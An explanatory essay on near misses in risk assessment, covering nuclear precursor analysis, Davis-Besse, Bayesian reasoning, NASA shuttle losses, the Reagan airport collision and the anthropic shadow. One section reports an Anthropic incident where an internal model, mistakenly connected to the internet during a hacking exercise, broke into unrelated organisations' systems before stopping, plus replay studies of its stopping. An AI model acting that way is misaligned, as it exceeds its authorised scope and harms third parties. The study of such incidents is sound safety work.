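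The harm in question is severe damage to a reactor's core. A *precursor* is an event that could lead to that harm if other things also went wrong. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) sets out how analysts find and assess precursors, and the early reports added a final step that turned the results into an accident rate:

1. Plants report equipment failures and other unusual events to the NRC, as the law requires.
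2. Reviewers compare each report with a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or a failure of emergency cooling. About 85% of reports meet none of them and go no further.
3. For each remaining event, an analyst estimates the probability that it would have led to core damage.
4. The analysts add up these probabilities and divide by the number of reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

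For the third step, analysts use an *event tree*, a diagram that starts from a disturbance and branches at each safety function, depending on whether it works. They take everything that went wrong as given and estimate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail. Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid and one of its two emergency generators fails to start, but the other one starts. If the second generator had its usual 2% chance of failing, and staff would then have had a 10% chance of failing to restore power in time, the probability of core damage given the storm and the first generator's failure is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

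If nothing disturbed the plant but some safety equipment was out of order, the analyst instead calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted, so duration matters a lot. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes an operator at the Watts Bar plant who closed the wrong valve while the backup system was out for maintenance. The plant lost a cooling function altogether, but only for four minutes, and the NRC rated the significance as very low. At Catawba, a fault in the ventilation for one emergency generator lasted 274 days and counted as a precursor.

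NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives names to three levels of severity:

| Probability of core damage | Name |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor |

The lowest threshold is sometimes higher for events that disturb a plant. In 2024, plants submitted 165 reports, of which 24 passed the first screening and nine were precursors. The NRC added a tenth that had been found through an inspection rather than a report.

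For 1969 to 1979, analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports and found 169 precursors. From the precursors' probabilities, they estimated one core-damage accident every 435 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981, the same method gave one every 6,250 reactor-years. Sattison attributes the improvement to more reliable systems, extra protection and fewer failures that occurred together. But he warns against reading a long-term trend into the reports, because the NRC later changed its screening criteria and models.

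A few events dominate the totals. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled a great deal of safety equipment, and workers saved the core with improvised repairs that nobody could have counted on. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* points out that no rule required the warehouse to stock the spares they used, and that one mistake could have used up the little time they had. In 1982, the NRC estimated that another fire that disabled as much equipment would have a 39% chance of damaging the core.

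More recently, Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten years of the programme. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72, so a count of near misses can be a very poor guide to danger.

The sum also leaves out events that analysts cannot model. In 1990 they identified 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyse or lacked enough information. A single breakdown could also raise the earliest estimates twice, because analysts took the failure probabilities in the event trees partly from the same operating record as the precursors.

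### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shut down to refuel in February 2002. The previous August, the NRC had warned plants about cracks in the nozzles through which the control-rod machinery enters the head, the top of the reactor vessel. Staff inspected the nozzles and found three leaking. On 6 March, workers were removing repair equipment from one of them when the nozzle tipped over and came to rest against its neighbour, according to the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

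The steel around the nozzle should have held it firmly. When workers cleared away deposits of boric acid, a chemical in the cooling water, they found a cavity about five inches long and four to five inches wide. The acid had eaten through the head as far as its stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick. According to the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005), only this lining held back the reactor's coolant over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The owner thought the nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

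GAO (2004) called the corrosion of the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse the most serious safety issue in American commercial nuclear power since Three Mile Island. The report includes an image of rust and boric acid on the head that the NRC's resident inspector had seen in 2000. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an account of the lessons learned, says a task force judged the near miss preventable and faulted the owner, the industry and the NRC for not following up on what they knew.

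The discovery was partly luck. A planned inspection brought workers to the right place, but they were looking for cracked nozzles and investigated the head because one nozzle tipped over. Sattison says compliance with the reporting rules is "virtually absolute" because every plant has resident inspectors and the penalties are severe. But a plant can report only what its staff have noticed, so for years the NRC's annual totals left out one of the most dangerous conditions in the country.

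The NRC's analysts estimated how close the plant had come to an accident by simulating many possible histories of the corrosion. They based these on experts' estimates of how large the cavity might have been a year before its discovery, how long ago the damage began and how fast the cracks and the cavity might have grown. For each history, they checked whether the remaining metal would have given way. They also allowed for the chance that a cracked nozzle would shoot out of the head.

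| Size of leak | Usual chance in a year | Chance in the year before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 in 2,000 | 17% |
| Medium | 1 in 25,000 | 1.5% |
| Large | 1 in 200,000 | 3% |

The total chance of a serious leak that year was about one in five. A leak does not damage the core as long as emergency cooling works, but that system had problems too. Its pumps eventually have to reuse water that collects in a sump at the bottom of the building. In September 2002, six months after workers found the cavity, the owner reported that paint and other debris could clog the sump's screen. In October it emerged that debris could also wreck the high-pressure pumps.

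The NRC estimated a 20% chance that the sump would fail after a large leak, and an 80% chance that the pumps could not keep running if it did. With a 3% chance of a large leak, the probability of core damage by this route was 3% × 20% × 80%, or about 0.5%. Other routes brought the total to 0.6%, or 1 in 170, which is six times the threshold for a significant precursor. As of its report for 2018, the NRC had not identified another significant precursor since. The 0.6% estimate is rough because the analysis relied on expert judgement about the corrosion, and different assumptions about the sump gave answers from around 0.5% to nearly 10%.

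So how much luck was involved depends on the harm in question. The head had about a one in five chance of leaking seriously, and the core had perhaps a one in 170 chance of being damaged. A large leak was 6,000 times as likely as in a normal year.

Anyone who assessed the near miss in March 2002 would probably have assumed that emergency cooling was sound. The plant had not needed it, so the escape was no evidence that it worked. The sump fault would also have seemed minor by itself. Plants hardly ever need the sump, so the NRC's best estimates of the fault's separate contribution to the risk were a few in a million. But once the head had corroded, the sump became the main source of uncertainty about whether the core would have survived.

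### When a near miss should lower the estimated risk

Some people see a near miss as a warning, and others see it as proof that the system copes. In 1990 the risk analysts Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh used Bayes' rule to compare these views and found that a near miss can justify raising or lowering the estimated risk, depending on what people knew beforehand.

A simple version of the calculation shows why. Call an event dangerous if it could end in harm, whether or not it does. Then

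accident rate = rate of dangerous events × chance that a dangerous event ends in harm

A near miss is a dangerous event that ended without harm. It raises the estimate of how often dangerous events happen and lowers the estimate of how likely one is to cause harm. The effect on the overall risk estimate depends on which of the two changes more. An estimate based on little evidence changes a lot.

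Suppose that what people already know about the rate is worth as much as having seen *a* dangerous events, and what they know about the chance of harm is worth as much as having seen how *b* of them ended. Under the standard priors for such problems, one near miss multiplies the estimated accident rate, compared with the same period without one, by

(*a* + 1)/*a* × *b*/(*b* + 1)

| Situation | *a* | *b* | Effect on the estimated accident rate |
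|---|---|---|---|
| A brick falls at a site that seemed secure, onto a street where people know the odds | 1 | 100 | × 1.98 |
| People have learned about both factors from the same ten falls | 10 | 10 | × 1.00 |
| Bricks fall all the time, and a new net catches its first one | 100 | 1 | × 0.50 |

The near miss raises the estimated risk if people knew less about how often dangerous events happen than about how they end, and lowers it if they knew more. In the middle row, the two effects cancel exactly.

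This calculation assumes that the two factors are independent. Often they aren't, because the carelessness that left a brick loose may also have left the net torn. At Davis-Besse, the same owner had let acid build up on the head and debris build up near the sump. Finding the acid was a reason to expect problems elsewhere in the plant, including in the barriers that would have had to stop an accident.

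### Ten near misses and no accident

Now take a system that has carried out 1,000 operations with ten near misses and no accident. It may seem that the ten escapes should add something to the clean record. They do limit the chance *h* that a dangerous event ends in harm, since a high value would make ten escapes in a row unlikely. Setting the probability of ten escapes to 5%, as in the rule of three, gives

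(1 − *h*)^10 = 0.05

so *h* is at most about 26%. Dangerous events happened in 1% of operations, and 26% of 1% is 0.26%. Someone who ignored the near misses and applied the rule of three to the 1,000 operations would get 0.3%, which is hardly any worse.

Even that small gain is doubtful, because it treats the 1% as exact. Ten near misses in 1,000 operations are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The rule of three, a cruder approximation, puts *h* at no more than 3/10, and 3/10 × 10/1,000 is again 3/1,000. The number of near misses cancels out, so counting them alone doesn't lower the limit on the accident rate.

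Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, note that near misses can help to estimate accident rates when accidents are scarce. The help has to come from information about *h* beyond the bare count, such as tests of the barriers or a model like the NRC's. Somebody has to look into each of the ten near misses and find out what stopped it:

| What stopped the ten near misses | Chances of harm, added up | Estimated accident rate |
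|---|---|---|
| A tested barrier that fails 1 time in 1,000 | 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The barrier nine times, and once a coincidence that would fail 1 time in 5 | 9 × 0.001 + 0.2 = 0.209 | About 1 in 4,800 |
| Ten such coincidences | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 1 in 500 |

The log is the same in every row, but the estimates differ by a factor of 200. The last row is plausible, since ten coincidences of this kind would all turn out well about one time in nine. In the middle row, the single coincidence contributes 96% of the estimated risk, much as two precursors out of 74 dominated the NRC's total. An investigator with little time should start with the near misses that no known barrier explains.

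### Replaying an AI agent's near miss

The NRC could not repeat the events of 2002, so it relied on experts' estimates of how the corrosion might have progressed. When a near miss involves an AI agent (a model that carries out a task through a long series of actions), researchers can recreate the situation from the log and let the model act again.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in September 2026 with an internal research model that had attacked real organisations during a test. The company found the incident only by searching old logs. The model's task was to break into a practice machine. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. When the practice machine shut down partway through, the model went looking for it. It ran some checks, concluded that the internet it could reach was a replica, and broke into systems belonging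 to unrelated organisations.

Eventually the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. The break-ins had already done harm, so this was an incident, but it was also a near miss for any further harm the model would have done. Someone reading only the log could reasonably think a barrier had worked, because the model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real.

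Anthropic replayed the run from that point and let the model take up to ten further actions each time. It stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. When researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, it never stopped. They also started the model's reasoning with a sentence of their own, and it always stopped if the sentence asserted that the situation was real, never if it asserted that the internet was simulated, and 14% of the time if it was neutral. The model could therefore stop, but whether it became convinced that it should was largely a matter of chance.

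Anthropic cautions that an agent that is unlikely to stop at any one point may still be likely to stop eventually if it gets many roughly independent chances. Many people's small chances of finding the xz backdoor could add up in the same way. At a 5.5% chance of stopping for every ten actions, the agent would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. If the chances are strongly correlated, it might instead carry on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

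Another of Anthropic's experiments, however, suggests that an agent's opportunities to stop are correlated. In a separate incident involving a model named Claude Mythos 5, researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the scope of the task. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if three turns had passed since the reminder. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the internal model's run. If an agent's own activity makes it more likely to continue, its later opportunities to stop are not independent of the earlier ones. Even an agent that is sure to stop after 500 actions can do a lot of damage before then.

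In the replays, a Claude model stood in for the outside systems and may have answered differently from the real ones. The replays also started late in the run, after the agent had broken into several systems, so the 5.5% describes an agent that was already misbehaving rather than one starting a task.

Replays can also show whether a new barrier would have helped. Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason to think the test environment had broken. When the replays started at the point where the practice machine shut down, the model used this option within four turns every time. When they started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it did so within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

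## Why people read near misses as reassurance

An assessor should ask what stopped a near miss. Most people seem to judge it by how it ended instead, and because it ended well, they feel safer than before.

### Rating a lucky manager

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a fictional manager of an uncrewed space mission. The manager was short of time and had skipped a review that might have caught a design flaw. Some participants read that the mission went smoothly. Others read that the flaw caused trouble after launch but the spacecraft survived by chance, and the rest read that the same trouble destroyed it. The manager got about the same ratings when the spacecraft survived by chance as when the mission went smoothly, but significantly lower ratings when the spacecraft was destroyed.

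The manager made the same decisions in all three stories, so someone judging only the decisions would have given three similar ratings. If they also treated the outcome as evidence about the decisions, they would have rated the lucky manager close to the failed one, because both outcomes exposed the same flaw. The participants did neither, and people who worked on real space missions did no better than the students.

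In further experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided each day how much risk to take with its wheels. Everyone saw the same failure data, but only one group read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the riskier option.

This may be reasonable, since a near miss can sometimes justify a lower estimate of the risk, as with the new net that catches its first brick. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and rejected it. People who had read about near misses felt less at risk, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. The participants had just read the failure data, though, so some may have repeated a figure without believing it. If Dillon and Tinsley are right, an organisation can keep an accurate risk estimate in its files while its staff take more and more chances.

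### Resilient and vulnerable near misses

A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how someone describes it. After a brick lands a metre from a pedestrian, the site manager could report that a brick fell and did no harm, or that it almost killed someone. Dillon, Tinsley and their colleague Matthew Cronin call a near miss *resilient* when people see it as a disaster that did not occur, and *vulnerable* when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. These terms describe people's impression of the system, so a near miss can seem resilient even when only luck prevented the harm.

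In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin tested the distinction in three imagined situations: leaving home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. Some participants had real expertise with the hazard and others had little. In each situation, people who saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk. Presenting it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and led more people to take precautions.

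That comparison does not show whether the resilient description makes people careless or the vulnerable one makes them careful. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, therefore included people who read about no near miss. Faced with a hurricane, people who had read about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who had read about none or about one with obvious signs of damage. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general, but did not change their appetite for risk.

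In *Close encounters*, an article for the disaster-prevention site PreventionWeb, Dillon suggests that near misses change how bad people expect the event to be, rather than how likely they think it is. If so, giving people better probabilities won't be enough. They also need to hear what harm the near miss could have caused.

Newswise summarises earlier studies by the same three researchers, in which near misses involving floods and hurricanes made risk experts, as well as members of the public, behave less protectively. But the same few people ran all these experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. People also differ in how readily they see near misses as resilient or vulnerable. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale that measures this, developed with 298 online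 respondents. Scores on it predicted how people responded to an imagined disaster.

Evidence from real hurricanes gives some reason for doubt. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran approached later that year. As Dillon recounts, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked among these people for a "cry wolf" effect, in which a false alarm makes people ignore the next warning. They did not find one, since the needless evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran. Because Dow and Cutter were studying false alarms, their result doesn't directly contradict the experiments, but it suggests that other considerations can outweigh the memory of a past escape when a real storm is coming.

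### O-rings and foam

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings were meant to stop hot gas from leaking through the joints between segments of its booster rockets, but one joint leaked that cold morning. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely, but engineers had found O-rings eroded by gas after some of them, starting with the second.

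The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In an appendix to its report, he criticised NASA for treating earlier flights with eroded O-rings as evidence that it was safe to fly again. When playing Russian roulette, he wrote, the fact that "the first shot got off safely is little comfort for the next". A player who spins the cylinder of a six-shooter before each shot has a 58% chance of surviving three shots, but the fourth is as dangerous as the first.

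The comparison is a little harsh, because the player knows the odds and NASA's engineers did not. Each flight that survived erosion was some evidence that shuttles could survive it, but only in the conditions of that flight, and the weather could change. Challenger launched in colder weather than any earlier flight. The four earlier flights with the coldest joints had all come back with damaged O-rings, compared with three of the roughly 20 warmer ones.

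Feynman objected to how NASA calculated its safety margin. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of its radius. In a test, engineers had to cut a full radius deep before a ring failed, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. He said the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack, just as the shuttle's designers did not intend the O-rings to erode.

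The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term *normalisation of deviance* for the way NASA came to accept the erosion. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she argues that the engineers and managers were mostly following the rules. When they first saw erosion, they recognised that the joint was not behaving as designed. They analysed the damage, found an explanation and a safety margin, and formally accepted the risk. Similar erosion on the next flight was then within their experience, and slightly worse erosion was only a small step beyond it. They could therefore reach a dangerous position without anyone making a decision that seemed reckless at the time.

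NASA did much the same with foam. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart during re-entry, killing another seven people. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. The shuttle's original design requirements prohibited foam shedding, but investigators found that it had happened on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which they had images. The damage had always been repairable, so NASA came to think of foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece hit one of the boosters, and managers let shuttle flights continue while engineers investigated.

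Managers can influence how often their staff notice near misses. According to ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, Peter Madsen, a business professor at Brigham Young University, and several colleagues found that people at NASA recognised more near misses when leaders stressed a project's importance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency. Columbia launched in a period when NASA was reporting few near misses.

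### The collision near Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided beside Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was following a charted route along the Potomac River, where the maximum altitude was 200 feet. The jet was about to land on a runway whose approach path crossed that route. Even a helicopter flying at the 200-foot limit along the river's east bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

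The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, then looked at how often aircraft had come close to each other before. Michigan Public (2025) reported the first counts, and the board's chairwoman, Homendy, gave Congress others a year later in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026).

| What the data showed | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
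| A plane and a helicopter within one nautical mile and 400 feet in height | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| A plane and a helicopter within 1,500 feet and 200 feet in height | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
| A helicopter on one of two river routes within 500 feet of a plane | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |
| Automatic reports of a possible risk near the airport | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 |

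The airport handled 944,179 commercial flights in the period covered by the first two rows, or about one close encounter for every 62 flights. These figures alone can't show that Washington was unusually dangerous. Homendy points out that aviation has no standard definition of "too close", which makes it hard to compare airports.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had access to most of this information. Its staff reviewed the 874 automatic reports and classed none as a near collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls during the same period. The reviewers mainly checked whether anybody had broken a rule. Often nobody had, because controllers routinely used *visual separation*, in which a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it. Two aircraft could then pass very close to each other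 while complying with the rules.

If the pilots' eyesight kept the aircraft apart, each encounter was a success for that barrier. The NTSB found several reasons to doubt that it did. An Army instructor admitted that he sometimes answered a controller's warning before he had spotted the plane, if he knew it was far away. The helicopter's instructor probably had the same habit, because he replied so quickly on the night of the accident. Even pilots who are looking often see the other aircraft too late. According to a model Homendy cites, when two aircraft close at 120 knots in daylight, the chance of spotting the other one doesn't reach 85% until 12 seconds before impact. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before the collision, and the helicopter's crew never realised they were about to hit anything.

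The electronic safeguards were weak there too. The jet had a system that can issue instructions to climb or descend to avoid a collision, but it does not issue them below 900 feet, to avoid nuisance alarms. The control tower also had an alarm, which sounded about 20 seconds before impact. Controllers often heard this alarm, and it was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half-hour before the accident. Researchers estimate that 81% to 87% of such alarms are a nuisance, and each one that comes to nothing makes the next easier to discount.

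The NTSB concluded that years of relying on visual separation had led controllers and helicopter crews to drift into riskier habits, and it cited Vaughan's normalisation of deviance. It used the term slightly differently from Vaughan, since the helicopter crews were ignoring a requirement to see a plane before asking for visual separation, whereas NASA had accepted the O-ring erosion through its official procedures. In both cases, each uneventful flight made the practice seem more acceptable.

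Some people did read the near misses as warnings. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in about the same place. In response, a group of the airport's controllers proposed that the FAA move or remove that part of the route. They repeated the proposal in later years, but the FAA did not adopt it. The FAA also refused their request to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, partly because the term applied to movements on the ground.

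The NTSB named the placement of the route as a probable cause in its accident summary, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*. It also blamed the FAA for failing to review its routes and data and to act on recommendations, and the air traffic system for relying too much on visual separation. The helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the controllers' workload and errors in the Army's altimeters also contributed. According to Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026), many of these problems may have been harmless individually. A system with many such problems can produce near misses for years before the problems all coincide.

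### What airlines have learned

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley examined accidents and near misses at US airlines between 1990 and 2007. Airlines became safer after accidents, their own or other airlines', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* quotes the researchers' warning that near misses "may masquerade as success". A column published by AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, calls it "unequivocal" that people find near misses more reassuring than alarming, but that is too strong for airlines.

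This fits the experiments, and the data come from real airlines rather than hypothetical choices. But the near misses were not randomly assigned. An airline that has just had several alarming ones may be going through an unusually bad spell, in which case its record would improve somewhat even if it learned nothing.

The aviation industry has also worked hard to find out about near misses. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and others. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. Controllers at Reagan airport had a similar programme, which received 520 reports related to the airport between January 2011 and August 2023.

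Such programmes make near misses more likely to be detected, but some still go undetected. Through one programme, pilots reported about 18 close calls a year between planes and helicopters near Reagan airport. Radar data for the two river routes show about 67 encounters a year within 500 feet. The comparison is rough because other programmes also received reports, but many encounters probably went unreported. The Army brigade responsible for the helicopter had no reports of near collisions because its pilots hardly used the reporting system.

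Fear can also keep people quiet. One FAA safety specialist would not talk to investigators until she retired, and then said she had been harassed for objecting to unsafe practices. Other people didn't know they had anything to report. When a plane's collision-avoidance system warns its crew about a helicopter that lacks the same equipment, the helicopter's pilot may never find out. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had triggered such warnings, which suggests that telling people can help. The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, promptly notify everyone involved in one, and publish a database of them.

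### When a near miss is a success

Reassurance is reasonable when a barrier stopped the failure as designed. Suppose two airliners are on a collision course. Their collision-avoidance systems tell one crew to climb and the other to descend, both obey, and the planes pass with the planned distance between them. The airlines can fairly take that as evidence that the system works.

When a collision-avoidance system keeps two planes apart, its success is evidence about only that one barrier and does not excuse whatever put the planes on a collision course. The risk also depends on how often the system is needed. Within ten nautical miles of Reagan airport, planes received about 15 instructions a month to climb or descend. At that rate, a system that failed one time in 100 would fail nearly twice a year, though most of those failures would not end in a collision.

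People can also trust a barrier that they have no good reason to rely on. Each joint in the shuttle's boosters had two O-rings, and the second was supposed to hold if gas got past the first, so an engineer who saw damage to the first could take comfort from the second. But by the end of 1982, NASA had concluded that the joint could flex enough to stop the second ring from sealing, and it no longer classified the joint as having a backup.

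Assessors can guard against this by checking what the designers expected to happen. Nobody designed O-rings to erode or foam to fall off, so a flight that survived either did not show that the design worked. Visual separation is harder to judge because it was an official barrier, and a reviewer could count every harmless encounter in its favour without knowing whether the pilots had seen each other. The reviewer would have to ask the pilots, while they still remembered the flight, when they first saw the other aircraft.

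## Survivor bias, and the opposite error of reading silence as danger

After a near collision, an investigator can ask the pilots what they saw. A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to report it, so anyone who reads the record of such disasters will find it clean. Some researchers conclude that this record makes the risk look far too low, or even that it is worthless as evidence. Others think survival is ordinary evidence of low risk.

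### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues for distrusting the record. In its main example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it.

Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. Over a million years, 500 have no eruption and 500 have one, and people survive on only 50 of those 500. That leaves 550 inhabited planets. If everyone on them checks the local geology, people on only 50 will find evidence of an eruption. From those results, the survivors would put the risk at about 9%, when it is really 50%.

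The gap widens as the eruptions get deadlier. If nobody could live through an eruption, no survivor would find one in the past. Ćirković and colleagues say we "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events. They call the part of possible history that survivors cannot observe the *anthropic shadow*.

Ćirković and colleagues apply the idea to particle accelerators, which a few people feared might destroy the planet. Hut and Rees argued in 1983 that cosmic rays with more energy than any accelerator could reach have been hitting the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years, and both are still here. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this record is not reassuring, because nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed.

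Evidence from elsewhere is less vulnerable to this problem. Astronomers can estimate how often stars explode by watching other galaxies, where explosions don't affect whether anyone survives here to count them. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts that the anthropic shadow exists but thinks its direct effect is modest. He estimates that it shortens the time Earth will probably stay habitable by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves millions of years. He worries more that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a surprisingly small human action could set it off.

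### Nets and firing squads

Whether a selection effect cancels evidence depends on how the observations were selected. The philosopher Elliott Sober discusses a standard case, a fishing net with six-inch holes. Every fish in the net will be longer than six inches whether or not the pond also has smaller ones, so the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is 1.

The case of a firing squad seems similar at first. Twelve marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. If they hadn't, the prisoner would not be alive to think about it. Sober once argued that the prisoner therefore can't treat survival as evidence that the marksmen meant to miss, although a bystander can.

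Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, objected that this view confuses the prisoner's background knowledge of being alive before the shots with the new evidence of being alive after them. Even if each marksman had a 10% chance of missing by accident, all twelve would miss about one time in a trillion, so the prisoner has excellent reason to think they missed on purpose.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) modifies the fishing story by supposing that someone who knew the pond designed the net to catch every fish in it. The large holes are then evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though the net still could not have caught any. A result can therefore be informative even when we could not have seen a different one, as long as the filter itself is evidence about the question.

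His other example is closer to the clean records that most assessors see. A researcher finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, and none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher selected only people who were still alive. If the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be very good evidence. A software company that shows off ten long-standing customers without a break-in may have selected them in the same way, since customers who suffered break-ins may have left. An assessor should ask about everyone who started, including those who left. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that this problem has no special connection with observers and can affect anything that passes through a filter.

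### Why survival may still count

Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the 5.5 but thinks it answers the wrong question. The figure is what survivors will typically see given a known true rate, whereas survivors want to work out the rate from what they have seen.

Suppose people have lived through eleven million-year periods and found traces of one eruption in the rocks. They are deciding whether the rate is 1 eruption in 11 periods, which matches the record, or 1 in 2. Each eruption again has a 90% chance of killing everyone.

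| Evidence | Chance if the rate is 1 in 11 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all eleven periods | 39% | 0.14% | Favours 1 in 11 by a factor of 281 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that they survived | 9.9% | 39% | Favours 1 in 2 by a factor of 3.9 |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.054% | Favours 1 in 11 by a factor of 72 |

Given survival, finding an eruption is evidence for the higher rate, which is the effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues. But survival itself is much stronger evidence for the lower rate. Thomas calls leaving survival out a form of *base-rate neglect*, the mistake of ignoring how likely something was before the latest piece of evidence. With a long enough record, the best estimate is the rate in the record. On this view, the rule of three works for disasters that nobody could survive, just as it does for anything else.

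Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth and was never in danger from its volcanoes. The Martian can treat Earth's survival as evidence, like any spectator. An Earthling can know all the same facts about both planets and differs only in being the Earthling. Thomas sees no reason why that difference should affect anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

King (2023), in *Anthropically Blind*, reaches the same conclusion by asking what someone should plan to believe before the danger starts. A player faces a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to land on zero every time. If it ever lands on one, the player dies. Before each flip, the player forecasts the chance of a one, and a friend gets cookies according to the forecast's accuracy, even if the player dies. After seven zeros, the forecast that earns the friend the most cookies on average is 1 in 258, which is also what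 Bayes' rule gives. A player who thinks survival is uninformative would still forecast 25%.

King adds that if bizarre coincidences kept preventing a disaster, we would naturally conclude that something was protecting us. That is right, but the protection might last only until conditions change, like the protection from the empty street below the scaffold.

The dispute depends on whether people should treat their own existence as evidence or take it for granted. If they take it for granted, they can learn nothing from having survived. Thomas admits that his answer relies on a contested choice about when to match beliefs to known chances. The number of worlds may matter too. In the discussion of *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier post that also defends the simple estimate, one participant limits the claim to a single world. If there are enormous numbers of planets, some will have survivors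 however dangerous volcanoes are, so the existence of survivors somewhere is unsurprising. A critic of the shadow can answer that we also know that this particular planet survived.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument. Thomas discusses a study by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who took humanity to be 200,000 years old. If natural disasters had a 7 in 100,000 chance of wiping us out each year, we would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long. It would be strange to ignore this just because humans had to survive to do the calculation.

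### What the nuclear close calls show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no accident is known to have caused a nuclear explosion. People sometimes dismiss the first part of this record because a nuclear war might have killed everyone who now cites it.

*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, a blog post by Jessica Taylor, works through the objection. Suppose the Cold War was equally likely to have carried a 99% or a 10% risk of human extinction. Survival had a 1% chance in the dangerous case and a 90% chance in the safer one, so surviving favours the safer case by 90 to 1. Taylor gets this answer from both main theories about reasoning from one's own existence. One treats a person as a random pick from whoever exists, and the other also gives more weight to worlds with more people. They agree here because every world still possible after the Cold War has the same population.

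But few people think the risk was 99%. Survival favors a 10% risk over a 50% risk by a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which would raise the probability of the 10% figure from even odds to 64%. The Cold War was a single trial, so its outcome is weak evidence about more moderate risks, with or without an anthropic shadow.

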